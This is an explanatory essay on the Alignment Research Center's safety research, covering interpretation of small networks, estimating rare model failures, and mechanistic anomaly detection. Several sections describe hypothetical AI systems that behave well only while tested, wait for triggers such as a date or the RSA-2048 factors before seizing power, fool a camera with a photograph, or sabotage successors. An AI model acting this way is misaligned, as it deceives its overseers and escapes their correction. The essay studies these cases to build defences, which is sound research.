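The next largest network that ARC's researchers have put substantial effort into has 432 weights. They approximately understand five of its sixteen hidden neurons, which the table describes. The maximum in these descriptions includes zero. The last column gives each neuron's value, as predicted from its description, after the inputs 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

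| Neuron | What it approximately holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The maximum before the latest number | 1.2 |
| 4 | How far the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The maximum minus the latest number | 0.3 |
| 6 | The maximum with the previous number left out, minus the latest number | 0.3 |
| 1 | The maximum with the number before that left out, minus the latest number | 0 |

These descriptions follow from the weights. Neuron 2 adds the old values of neurons 2 and 4. These are the earlier maximum and the amount by which the last number raised it, so their sum is the maximum so far, M. Neuron 4 computes ReLU(x − M), where x is the new number. This is the amount by which x exceeds M, or zero if x is not a new maximum. The two neurons form a small circuit that tracks the maximum and receives almost no signal from the rest of the network.

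The other three neurons use this circuit. Neuron 7 computes ReLU(M − x), which equals max(M, x) − x, or the new maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same with the old value of neuron 2, which does not yet include the previous number. Neuron 1 adds the old values of neurons 2, 4 and 6, then subtracts neuron 7 and the latest number, which leaves out the number from two steps before.

A sensible way to find the second-largest number is to leave out one number at a time and take the maximum of the rest. In the example, the maximum stays at 1.2 when any smaller number is left out, and falls to 0.9, the second-largest, when 1.2 is left out. ARC's researchers designed a network by hand that does this for all ten positions and is right 99 per cent of the time.

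This is the clearest example of a circuit that researchers partly understand. They can describe five neurons precisely and derive the descriptions from the weights. They understand these neurons better than the attention heads in GPT-2 small, where they know several heads' roles only from what the heads do. But the descriptions have not led to an adequate estimate of the network's 95.3 per cent accuracy.

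Most of the other eleven neurons are too densely connected to separate easily into small circuits. The trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, so it can't be a straightforward copy of the hand-built one, which needs 22 to compute the ten maximums. Researchers have not matched most of the 16 to neurons in the hand-built version. The description of the five neurons also doesn't explain how the network turns its information about maximums into the position of the second-largest number.

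Using the hand-built network's accuracy of 99 per cent to estimate the trained network's, which is 95.3 per cent, would give a figure 3.7 percentage points too high. Estimating the trained network's accuracy by running it on about 33 random sequences would typically produce an error of the same size. The trained network fails on 4.7 per cent of sequences, compared with 1 per cent for the hand-built one, so most of the trained network's failures come from something that the hand-built version leaves out.

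Approximation error is one likely source. The weights that the descriptions treat as 1 or −1 are only close to those values, and small differences can grow as the network applies the same weights again. Suppose each update multiplied the stored maximum by 1.02 instead of 1. After eight updates, a maximum of 1.5 would have grown to 1.76. If the next number were 1.7, the network would not treat it as a new maximum and could give the wrong answer. The error would not matter if the next number were 0.3 or 2.5. Estimating the accuracy therefore requires knowing how large the errors are, how they combine, and how often the numbers are close enough together for the errors to matter.

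The problem gets worse for neurons that depend on others. Neuron 1 takes input from four neurons, each with its own errors, and works only if the right quantities cancel. A description such as "the maximum with one number left out" can be very accurate on most sequences but wrong on exactly those where the network fails.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has publicly challenged researchers to design a mechanistic method for estimating this network's accuracy that matches random sampling. Testing a method on noisy copies of the network takes little effort, and AlgZoo includes five other trained networks of the same design for a better test. ARC would regard success on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, as a major research breakthrough. Full understanding, by the standard of surprise accounting, would be even harder to achieve.

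ARC's researchers expect a solution to combine descriptions of neurons with the case-by-case checking that worked on the two smaller networks, and they expect an algorithm to do most of the work. They see their own analysis, which is closer to traditional interpretability, mainly as a warm-up.

### Later attempts

Several readers of the AlgZoo post tried to interpret the network. One found a simple formula for the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the other hidden neurons. Each signal is approximately

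a M + b max(S, 0),

where M is the largest number so far and S the second-largest. The coefficients a and b depend on how many steps ago the largest number arrived. The formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these signals, but closer to 95 per cent for some subsets of the data. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this pattern, and had not examined most of the other neurons or found out how the network keeps track of the position of the second-largest number.

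The formula extends the earlier descriptions to another neuron and shows that the network tracks the second-largest number as well as the largest. However, the reader fitted the coefficients to recorded activations instead of deriving them from the weights.

Another reader, Martin Keane, studied the whole network. Disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced the network's accuracy, so the eleven unexplained neurons can't be ignored. Keane grouped the neurons by behaviour, including "comparators", which compare new numbers with earlier ones, and "wave neurons". The network also seemed to represent its answer in two ways, depending on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

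In Keane's account, the hidden neurons' activations follow a spiral path as the network reads more numbers, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A separate adjustment, about a quarter as large, helps the network distinguish the position of the second-largest number from that of the largest. Another participant thought this was getting close to a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, but pointed out that Keane had observed the correlations rather than deduced them.

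Keane then tried a more mathematical approach. Once we know which neurons are active at each step, the rest of the computation is linear, so we can combine the later steps into a single matrix. Keane found that the pattern of active neurons was quite stable after a large number arrived, and calculated a separate matrix for each pair of positions the two largest numbers could occupy. With ten positions, there are 90 combinations, few enough to analyse one by one.

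Keane reduced the number of cases by setting every number except the two largest to zero, and found that the network was then always right. An estimate based only on these simplified sequences would be 100 per cent, which is 4.7 percentage points too high and no better than sampling about 20 sequences. The network fails only when the other eight numbers are present, so a mechanistic estimate has to account for how those numbers disturb the computation. Keane was unsure whether the work answered the challenge as posed.

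ARC still considered these networks unsolved in late summer. Jacob Hilton (2026), ARC's vice-president of research, described small trained networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk he gave on 31 August at IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability* workshop. He proposed matching the accuracy of sampling as a practical intermediate target, but said even this can be surprisingly hard. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution to the challenge.

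The contest ARC launched in May does not fill the gap, because it uses networks with random weights. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The problem is much harder for language models. In *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, the organisation's new executive director gives the example of randomly generated maths problems. People can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves them, but they cannot deduce the rate from how the model works.

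The director thinks it very likely that good explanations of such behaviour exist. ARC is also betting that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, though the director puts the chance of this below 50 per cent. Surprise accounting is relevant only to the first bet. It can show that a 40-bit explanation is as short as anyone should expect, but it doesn't measure the work of finding one. People have explained the ten-weight network by hand but have so far failed to explain the 432-weight one. This is some evidence that the work grows quickly with size, although ARC is relying on algorithms rather than people to explain larger models.

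## Using explanations to estimate rare failures and flag unusual behaviour

ARC wants explanations of trained networks mainly for two purposes. *Low probability estimation* means estimating how often a model will do something too rare to show up in tests. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* means noticing when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. Either could expose a model that behaves well only while people are checking it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

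### Turning a rare failure into a number

Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, imagines developers who can run a model and a catastrophe detector on only 10,000 inputs. If they see no catastrophe, they can't tell whether its probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. For a model that handles a billion requests a day, 1 in 100,000 means 10,000 catastrophes a day, while 1 in a trillion means about one every three years. A rare failure can also become common when the inputs change, for instance because someone searches for prompts that trigger it.

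A good estimate could also help developers remove the failure. The Alignment Research Center proposes a form of adversarial training in which an attacker program searches for an input distribution that maximizes the estimated probability of catastrophe, while another program adjusts the model's weights to minimize it. The attacker only has to describe a kind of situation in which failure is unusually likely, rather than find an input on which the model actually fails, as ordinary adversarial training requires.

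Sampling can't provide the signal for this kind of training. If the model fails on one input in a billion, 10,000 samples will almost always contain no failures, and the estimate will be zero both before and after a small change to the weights. A calculated estimate can still change when the weights do. Suppose a harmful word scores on average 10 points less than the best of the other words, and the gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The harmful word gets the top score only when the gap is at least five standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. If a change to the weights widens the average gap to 11 points, the probability falls to about 2 in 100 million. Training can therefore make a failure less likely even if nobody has observed it.

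The scheme also needs a catastrophe detector that the model can't fool, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four ways of making such estimates. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and gave them sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's output was always the token with the highest score. For a target token t, the task was to estimate

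q_t = Pr[M(x) = t], for inputs x from D.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tests methods for estimating how likely a model is to output a given rare token. The target tokens were harmless stand-ins for harmful outputs, and had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. The paper presents the task as a simple setting for comparing methods that might eventually help prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later.

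Two of the methods use *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a different distribution, Q, that produces the target more often, and then correct for the change:

q_t = E[1{M(x) = t} · D(x)/Q(x)], for inputs x from Q.

The first factor is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. If a tenth of the inputs sampled from Q produce the target, and each is 100 million times less likely under D than under Q, the estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in a billion. One method constructs Q by using gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score. The other changes inputs at random, favouring changes that raise the score. Both methods have to find real inputs that produce the target.

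The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*, which does not require such inputs. They run the model on ordinary inputs, record activations or scores near the output, and calculate how likely a more extreme value is. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, as in the earlier example with the harmful word.

The second version, *quadratic logit decomposition*, first rescales the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. It then splits each activation into a part that points in a direction favouring the target and a remainder. If the two parts are independent, any first part could have occurred with any remainder, so 10,000 recorded activations provide 100 million combinations to check. The method again relies on the presumption of independence, which can fail even when the parts are uncorrelated.

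Importance sampling gave the best estimates, though activation extrapolation also did better than ordinary sampling. Matolcsi regards this as a negative result for ARC, since the methods inspired by its theory did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton argue for continuing with them because searching for inputs can be hopeless. For example, a model might misbehave only when the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits, begins with 60 zeros. Nobody knows a way to find such an input that is much better than trial and error, which would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. Someone who understood the model could treat the hash as random and estimate the probability of misbehaviour as 1 in 2⁶⁰.

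The experiments provide little evidence for or against using explanations. Activation extrapolation uses the weights of the model's last step, but it treats everything before that step only as a source of samples and assumes that unseen activations follow the same pattern as the recorded ones. ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates forbids this extrapolation. A method that explained how the earlier layers produce the activations might do much better, but nobody has built one for these models.

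### Later results

The ranking of these methods depends partly on how researchers score them. Wu and Hilton used a measure called Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. This suits a safety test, where underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if none of its samples produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore used a formula fitted to the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them.

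Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that in practice nobody would know the true probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets researchers choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They also introduce an estimator that starts with a collection of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It copies these and changes the copies at random, without letting them fall below the level already reached. It repeats this until the target has the highest score. If each of nine rounds keeps a tenth of the activations, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or 1 in a billion.

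On the benchmark Wu and Hilton designed, the new estimator did best on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and it tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition, which tends to overestimate, did better than the new estimator. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so its better results earlier may be partly due to the adjustment, which no developer could make for a real failure.

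None of the methods is precise. Parulekar and Liu report that the spread in a method's errors across tokens ranges from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000 (0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten). Their new estimator is less biased than quadratic logit decomposition but has a wider spread. It also relies on a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so it may count extreme activations that no text could produce. Even the "true" values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a probability of 1 in a billion means only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs.

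Other researchers have made progress by finding bad outputs instead of explaining them. As Parulekar and Liu describe, Rico Angell and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then used importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, a training method that learns to find low-reward outputs and makes them less likely. RePULSe balanced average reward against the probability of undesirable outputs better than the standard methods in the comparison. An explanation-based method would have to improve on these results, or work where a search finds no bad outputs.

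Estimates deduced from weights have worked best on random networks. Wu and colleagues found that their cumulant method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. One reason is that sampling becomes less accurate. With N runs and a true probability q, the typical error of sampling is about 1/√(Nq) of the true value, so a million runs give an error of about 10 per cent for an event with probability 1 in 10,000, and about 100 per cent for 1 in a million. The researchers suggest that training on calculated estimates could greatly reduce the risk of rare catastrophes, but they have not shown this for fully trained networks.

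### Probabilities lost in the estimate's error

Small errors matter more for rare events. In the example with the harmful word, suppose the true standard deviation of the gap is 1.8 instead of 2. The true probability is then about 1 in 70 million instead of 1 in 3.5 million, so an error of about 10 per cent in the standard deviation makes the estimate 20 times too high.

Some failures may be too unlikely to affect the estimate. Matolcsi recalls an example by Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, in which an AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Someone will eventually find the factors, and the system will then be able to check them and seize power. But any input distribution that developers write today would include the right factors with a probability below 1 in 10³⁰⁰. If the estimator's error were even one in a trillion,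 it would be far larger than this failure's contribution to the estimate, and training to lower the estimate would not change the system's plan.

According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated version of low probability estimation, but has not proposed one. Estimating over activations instead of inputs would let researchers ask what the model would do if its check of the factors succeeded, without having to know the factors. But a distribution fitted to ordinary activations would not include this case either, because the check has always failed. The estimator would need an explanation that identified the check and its consequences.

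Matolcsi also doubts that anyone could estimate the probability of ordinary but complicated events. His example is ChatGPT responding to a prompt of ten random English words with at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless ways, and he doesn't see how to add up their probabilities. ARC usually replies that its estimates can be imprecise as long as they reflect the relevant probabilities as well as the model itself does, which may be enough to avoid catastrophe. ARC gives the same answer for cases where correlations in real-world data make a failure more or less likely than one would expect from the network's structure.

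Matolcsi finds the standard hard to interpret, even after working at ARC. The standard has a fairly clear meaning for a model that is planning a coup, because the model must have some expectation of when its signal will come. But extracting that expectation is much like getting a deceptive model to reveal any other belief, and Matolcsi doesn't see how passing distributions through the network would help. For accidental failures, the model may have no expectation at all, so the standard requires very little.

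He has two further worries about using the estimate in training. An attacker may find it very hard to describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which the model is likely to fail, especially without knowing of any particular failure. Training may also lower the estimate without making the model safer, unless the estimator is very reliable. ARC hopes that building the explanation during training will help with the second problem.

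### The diamond and the camera

Developers would not have to anticipate a trigger if they could detect the model's response to it. For example, if a model's trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, a check inside the model that has always failed will succeed when the factors appear in its input. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch such changes before the model acts on them.

On Filan's podcast in 2023, ARC researcher Mark Xu compared the idea to quality control in a factory. If most widgets are good, the factory can measure each one and reject any with unusual measurements, even if nobody can define a bad widget. ARC wants to check a model's reasoning the same way, because the model's outputs may look normal when something has gone badly wrong.

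ARC's standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A camera films the diamond, and the developers judge the system by the camera image. On trusted inputs, where they are confident that nothing has gone wrong, the image shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Later, a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. Someone who looks only at the camera image can't tell that anything has changed. The AI system might even put up a photograph itself, if that were the easiest way to keep the image looking right.

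Suppose the system predicts the camera's picture using two internal values. The value d is 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and p is 1 if a photograph is in front of the camera. The system predicts that the camera will show a diamond (c = 1) if either d or p is 1. On the trusted inputs, d is always 1 and p is always 0. An explanation of the prediction would be that p is 0, so c equals d, and d is 1, so c is 1.

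| Situation | d | p | Model's prediction c | Value of c if p were 0, as the explanation assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty vault, no photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty vault with a photograph | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the model still predicts a picture of a diamond, but not for the reason that applied to every trusted input. A detector could flag this even if nobody knew that d represents a diamond or that p represents a photograph. It needs only the explanation, the new activations and a way to check whether the explanation still accounts for the output.

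A statistical detector would instead look for unusual activations. Suppose a third value, r, is 1 when it is raining, and none of the trusted inputs came from a rainy day. The statistical detector might raise an alarm the first time it rained, but an explanation-based detector would ignore r because r plays no part in predicting the picture. The statistical detector might also miss the change in p if that change were one small difference among thousands of activations.

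Xu described how the same method could catch a model that waits before misbehaving. Suppose a model checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50, and then tries to kill everyone. If training covers only the first 40 days, an explanation of its good behaviour has to include the fact that the check always finds a date before day 50. On day 50 this stops being true, and the detector raises an alarm. The developers can then take the model offline, even if they don't know what it was about to do.

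### Harmless novelty

Harmless things also happen for the first time, so a detector that flagged every change in a previously constant value would raise frequent false alarms. Xu himself pointed out that if a model's training data all came from before 2024, the arrival of 2024 would change such a value.

Xu thinks the problem is manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If developers have a million trusted inputs, a harmless mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million inputs will almost certainly occur on at least one of them. The detector can therefore flag any mechanism that did not occur on the trusted inputs, and its false alarm rate should be around one in a million.

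This works for one harmless mechanism but can fail when there are many. If a mechanism occurs with probability p, the chance that it is missing from N trusted inputs and appears on the next one is p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is never more than about 0.37/N. But if there are a million trusted inputs and 10,000 harmless mechanisms, each with a probability of one in a million, the chance that the next input triggers a false alarm is about 0.37 per cent. If one input in a million involves a real failure, and the detector catches them all, there will be about 3,700 false alarms for each real failure.

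The detector therefore needs a definition of "mechanism" broad enough that a few mechanisms cover nearly all harmless behaviour. Xu's example is a model that has learned to add. If it adds larger numbers than it has ever seen in the same way, the detector should not raise an alarm. Similarly, an AI journalist could report on an unprecedented coup by looking at the evidence and describing it, as it always does. If it started inventing facts, it would be using a new mechanism.

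Filan objected that a description broad enough to cover harmless novelty might cover dangerous behaviour too. Someone learning chess after other board games is thinking about new things, and their reasoning is the same as before only when described at a very high level. At that level, a model waiting for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing every day, including the day it acts. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection". In his account of the model that checks the date, he avoids the problem by choosing a more detailed description, in which the result of the check matters, but at that level of detail the arrival of 2024 looks suspicious.

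### Detectors without explanations

Experiments so far have mostly tested statistical detectors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used models trained to behave differently in certain contexts, for example to make systematic mistakes when a particular name appears in the prompt. They trained detectors to flag inputs on which the models' internal features differed substantially from those in the training environment, and tried many combinations of features and scoring rules.

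Some detectors distinguished normal from anomalous inputs very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. The researchers concluded that such techniques may be useful for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. The results are evidence that a model's internal features can be used to detect a change in its behaviour. They do not test ARC's proposal, because the detectors measured how unusual those features were. They did not work out why the model behaved as it did on trusted inputs and then check whether the same reason applied to a new one.

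The idea of using explanations to flag unusual behaviour may not yet be precise enough to test. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he couldn't begin to say how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while they study why models perform well. He still believes a working detector would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

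Matolcsi is more hopeful about anomaly detection than about low probability estimation. He doesn't expect it to solve the worst cases, but thinks the research could produce techniques that help alongside other safety methods. This seems right, since a detector that catches some failures is useful if people have the resources to investigate its alarms, whereas an estimate of one in a trillion is of little use if it could be wrong by a factor of a million.

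### Explanations that no person can read

Neither method requires a person to understand the explanation. The Alignment Research Center intends its explanations to be used by an algorithm because it expects trained networks to contain mathematical structures far too complicated for people to understand fully.

ARC argues that prediction is enough for its purposes. To train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, a program needs the estimate and the direction in which to change the weights, but people don't need to understand either. Requiring readable explanations could be dangerous, because an advanced model may use concepts people have no words for, and a description limited to familiar concepts would leave out anything that depended on the unfamiliar ones.

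Many interpretability researchers think an explanation should give people understanding, partly because people can use it to answer questions nobody has asked yet. Wang and colleagues knew that GPT-2 small finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, so they could predict that repeating both names would cause it to make more mistakes. An estimator might have predicted the size of the effect more accurately, but only if someone had thought to test that kind of sentence. In ARC's training scheme, an automated attacker would have to generate the questions, and Matolcsi doubts that it could.

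Developers also can't easily tell when to trust an explanation nobody can read. A simple program can check a proof of any length, but heuristic explanations have no equivalent check. Developers could test an estimator on common events by comparing its results with sampling, but for an event with a probability of one in a trillion, they would have to assume that it remained accurate. This is uncomfortably close to assuming that a model will behave well on untested inputs because it did so on tested ones. Surprise accounting might identify an incomplete explanation without anyone having to read it, but only if someone could count the bits of optimisation in a trained network.

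People may have some grounds for trust without understanding the whole explanation. The estimator could be a fairly short algorithm, and researchers could study its assumptions and prove theorems about its errors, as Wu and colleagues have done for random networks. A well-understood estimator might therefore be enough for training against rare failures, if people could also say what counts as a catastrophe.

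An anomaly detector could raise an alarm without anyone understanding the network, but someone would still have to decide how to respond. In the vault, a guard could check whether the diamond was there. Xu's more extreme example is an AI system that has killed everyone and hacked every sensor to hide it, which would leave nothing to check. Developers could shut the model down at every alarm, but with thousands of false alarms for each real failure, they would soon need to know what had changed inside the model and whether it was harmful.

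Deliberately repairing a model requires even more understanding. If developers wanted the AI system in the vault to stop relying on photographs but still recognise them, they would need to know which part of the network represents a photograph and what else uses that part. They could not learn this from an accurate estimate of how often the system would be fooled.

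## What may be left unexplained in a model trained on real data

The tiny networks in AlgZoo compare numbers, so their accuracy follows entirely from their weights and the definition of the task. A language model's accuracy also depends on facts about the world. For example, GPT-2 outputs "Obama" after "Barack". One could trace this to the 2008 election and the economic and political conditions behind it, but that history is not inside the model. An explanation of GPT-2 has to take as given that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text. This is an *empirical regularity*, a fact about the training data that a model has learned and that nothing inside the model explains further.

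In 2025, after leaving ARC, Matolcsi published three posts on the obstacles to ARC's plans. ARC recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections. Matolcsi thought the project was most likely to fail on empirical regularities.

### Where to stop explaining

An explanation has to include some regularities as unexplained premises. But it is useless for safety if one of those premises is that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, on the grounds that it did so in every test. Such an explanation accounts for all the test results, but a model that behaves well only to stop developers from retraining it would have produced the same results.

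Both premises state that one thing usually follows another, but they differ in what produces the pattern. GPT-2 may simply have stored an association between two names, whereas a deceptive model would behave well because of reasoning that someone could in principle find in its weights. Similarly, for the model that had learned which office each employee works in, a list of its stored answers was a good explanation only if the company had assigned the offices at random.

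One reader of the posts suggested avoiding real data. A generative model could produce the inputs from random numbers, and a catastrophe detector could score the outputs, so the probability of a catastrophe would be a purely mathematical quantity. Matolcsi replied that developers would have to train the generative model on real data, so its behaviour would depend on the same unexplained facts.

Hilton at first hoped that ARC could achieve something useful without solving the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, he accepted that no realistic safety application can avoid the problem, if only because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He still thought it would be easier to work out how to explain networks first, since that should make the problem more concrete.

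### Apples, the Moon and a limited budget

When Matolcsi wrote his posts, ARC planned to search for explanations automatically, using a loss function that rewarded explaining the important things, rather than draw an explicit line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. The search would be limited to some percentage of the compute used to train the model. ARC hoped that by the time the search reached this limit, the explanation would cover everything that could hide deception. Matolcsi calls the problem of directing this effort *capacity allocation*.

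One example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two facts. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But if the loss function rewarded that improvement, the search for explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned. This could take far more compute than training the model did, and the search might never reach the parts that matter for safety.

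Explaining only a model's reasoning and leaving out its knowledge of the world doesn't help much. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could separate the two. Some of the knowledge also matters for safety, such as what the model has learned about the situations it will meet after release. And a model's reasoning, like human psychology, may have quirks whose deep causes aren't part of the model's knowledge.

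Perhaps the loss function could reward explaining only what the model understands. Matolcsi worries that this treats the model too much like a person. He points out that it makes no sense to ask what a small network that finds the second-largest number "understands", and ARC was developing its methods on such networks.

One defender of the plan compared it to ordinary training. A language model doesn't have enough parameters to memorise every sentence about a falling fruit, so it has to learn a general rule for fruit and store "Obama" as a separate fact. Reducing the loss leads it to do this without anyone specifying which facts to treat in which way. With the right loss function, a search for explanations might separate rules from facts in the same way. Matolcsi was not convinced, because a model in training only has to learn what improves its performance. A search for explanations would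 also have to uncover scheming that doesn't improve performance, while ignoring countless other facts that don't improve it either.

ARC also considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector. A weaker model that developers trust might be able to judge a stronger model's actions if it had a very long time to think about each one. Researchers could then treat the two models as one large computation and explain why it rarely reports a catastrophe, which might help them find the relevant parts of the stronger model. But Matolcsi knew of no method for tracing relevance back through the detector.

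### Tools, people and goals

A model's success can also depend on things outside it. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems by using a calculator. Its weights may reflect an assumption that the calculator works, but they don't determine whether it does. If the calculator breaks, the success rate falls, but an estimate based only on the weights stays the same. The problem is harder for a model that searches the internet or talks to people, because no analysis of its weights could reveal everything about the internet or those people.

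In 2025, ARC said that the explanation should contain as much about the outside world as the model has learned. Matolcsi could not see what such an explanation would explain. If it used only the model's beliefs, it would seem to explain why the model expects to succeed, but ARC wanted to explain why it does succeed.

Explanations by goals, which Matolcsi calls teleological explanations, raise a further problem, because it is hard to explain much without them in a world full of people and AI systems. For example, people expect to find food in a shop, without knowing where it comes from or how it gets there, because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job.

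But the same reasoning would explain the AI system in the vault by saying that its goal is to keep the camera showing a diamond and that it is very competent, so the camera will show a diamond. This explanation is equally true whether the system guards the diamond or puts up a photograph, so it leaves out the difference that an anomaly detector is meant to find. The same problem arises if the system hires people or builds another AI system to do the work. Matolcsi never learned how ARC would decide how much of an explanation could take this form.

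### The value of a queen

Christiano, who wrote *Returning to ARC* and is again ARC's executive director, answered these points in 2026 by separating computation from data. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, and accepts empirical regularities only where inputs come from a source nobody can analyse.

Christiano illustrates the change with chess. In 2025 ARC expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as regularities that needed no explanation. He came to see this as a serious problem, because anyone allowed to assume the value of a queen could also assume that a model tells the truth. Under the new rule, the queen's value cannot be assumed, because it follows from the rules of chess and the programs playing. An estimator should be able to deduce, for example, that a program is 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a particular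 opponent if it loses its queen. It should also be more accurate than someone who plays out a number of games.

This standard is demanding. If the program normally wins half its games, it would win 1.9 per cent without its queen. In 1,000 games without the queen, it would win about 19, give or take four, so sampling would measure the reduction to within about one percentage point. The estimator has to do better than that by analysing the rules and both programs.

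Facts about real data remain premises, but Christiano wants them to be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, because a model can represent it with very few parameters. The statement that model M always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as M. It could be true of the data, for instance if someone had discarded every example on which M would misbehave, but no sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis when simpler facts and M's internal workings together explain the same behaviour. If the data have no simpler description, as when someone pairs inputs with outputs at random, the explanation can accept the pairs as they are.

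"Assistants in the training text are polite when users ask them to be" would be an acceptable premise, because it is short and doesn't mention M. It describes only the text, so it doesn't reintroduce the assumption. The explanation would still have to derive from the weights that M reproduces the pattern, and under what conditions.

ARC has also changed how it handles details that have no explanation. Its newer estimators, which become more accurate with more computing time, have the form

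G_m(X | π),

where m is the computing budget and, as before, X is the quantity to estimate and π is the advice. The advice describes all the structure that training has added. Endless unstructured detail remains, but the estimator deals with it by computing for longer, so nobody has to decide which details belong in the advice. The earlier circuit that output 1 on 502 of 1,024 settings works this way, since the advice stated only which bits mattered and the estimator did the counting. A very specific question may need some extra advice, roughly as long as the question itself.

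### What the revision answers and what it postpones

The revision makes clear where to stop explaining, at least for a purely computational system. It also makes ARC's programme easier to refute, because ARC can't blame an empirical regularity if it fails to explain a small network that finds the second-largest number.

Capacity allocation no longer arises within the model, because the advice should cover all its learned structure. Christiano acknowledges that it still arises for the data, since someone has to choose which facts about the world to include. He wants to include roughly the facts the model has learned. Because a model trained by gradient descent learns whatever lowers its loss, he expects that a description of the data good enough to predict the loss would include everything the model could have learned. In the apple and Moon example, the preference for simple premises could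 still favour a law of gravity over two separate facts. But the search for premises would now be an ordinary learning problem, and might take about as much compute as training the model.

The same scheme covers tools. A program can learn by prediction that a calculator gives correct answers, because this is a fact about the environment. The explanation then concerns the model's real success rate given that fact, not the model's own expectations. This answers Matolcsi's question in principle, although nobody has shown that it works for the internet or for people.

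The answer on goals is less complete. The new rule excludes "This AI system is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" as a premise because it describes a computation, but it might allow "The shop's staff are competent", because nobody can analyse the staff's brains. An AI system that hired people to put up the photograph could therefore still be a problem. Christiano agrees that building another AI system creates real uncertainty, for the first system as well as for its developers. He wants to give AI researchers, human or automated, techniques they can use, but he doesn't promise that ARC's methods would keep every later system safe.

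Christiano considers the treatment of real data less developed than the rest of the plan, and it is not ARC's main focus. He thinks researchers could test it fairly quickly once they can explain networks in purely computational settings. He admits that the revision makes the plan look more ambitious, because it moves the difficulty to the earlier steps. Matolcsi welcomed the update but felt he was no longer close enough to the work to assess it.

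### The planned sequence

Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, set out the steps in the center's mid-2026 account. Researchers would monitor training and detect structure as it appears in the weights. They would turn this structure into advice for an estimator and combine it with a description of the inputs the model will receive. The estimator would calculate a quantity that matters for safety, such as the probability that the model attempts a coup or sabotages the training of its successor. Finally, developers would train the model until the estimated probability was acceptably low.

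| Step | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the average output of a random network | Shown for wide, fairly shallow networks | Theorem and experiments by Wu and colleagues |
| Detect structure during training | Conjectured | No non-trivial case that ARC fully understands |
| Turn structure into advice | Partly shown | Partial solution for a network with one very wide hidden layer |
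| Describe real inputs from examples | Partly shown | Simple distributions whose general form is known |
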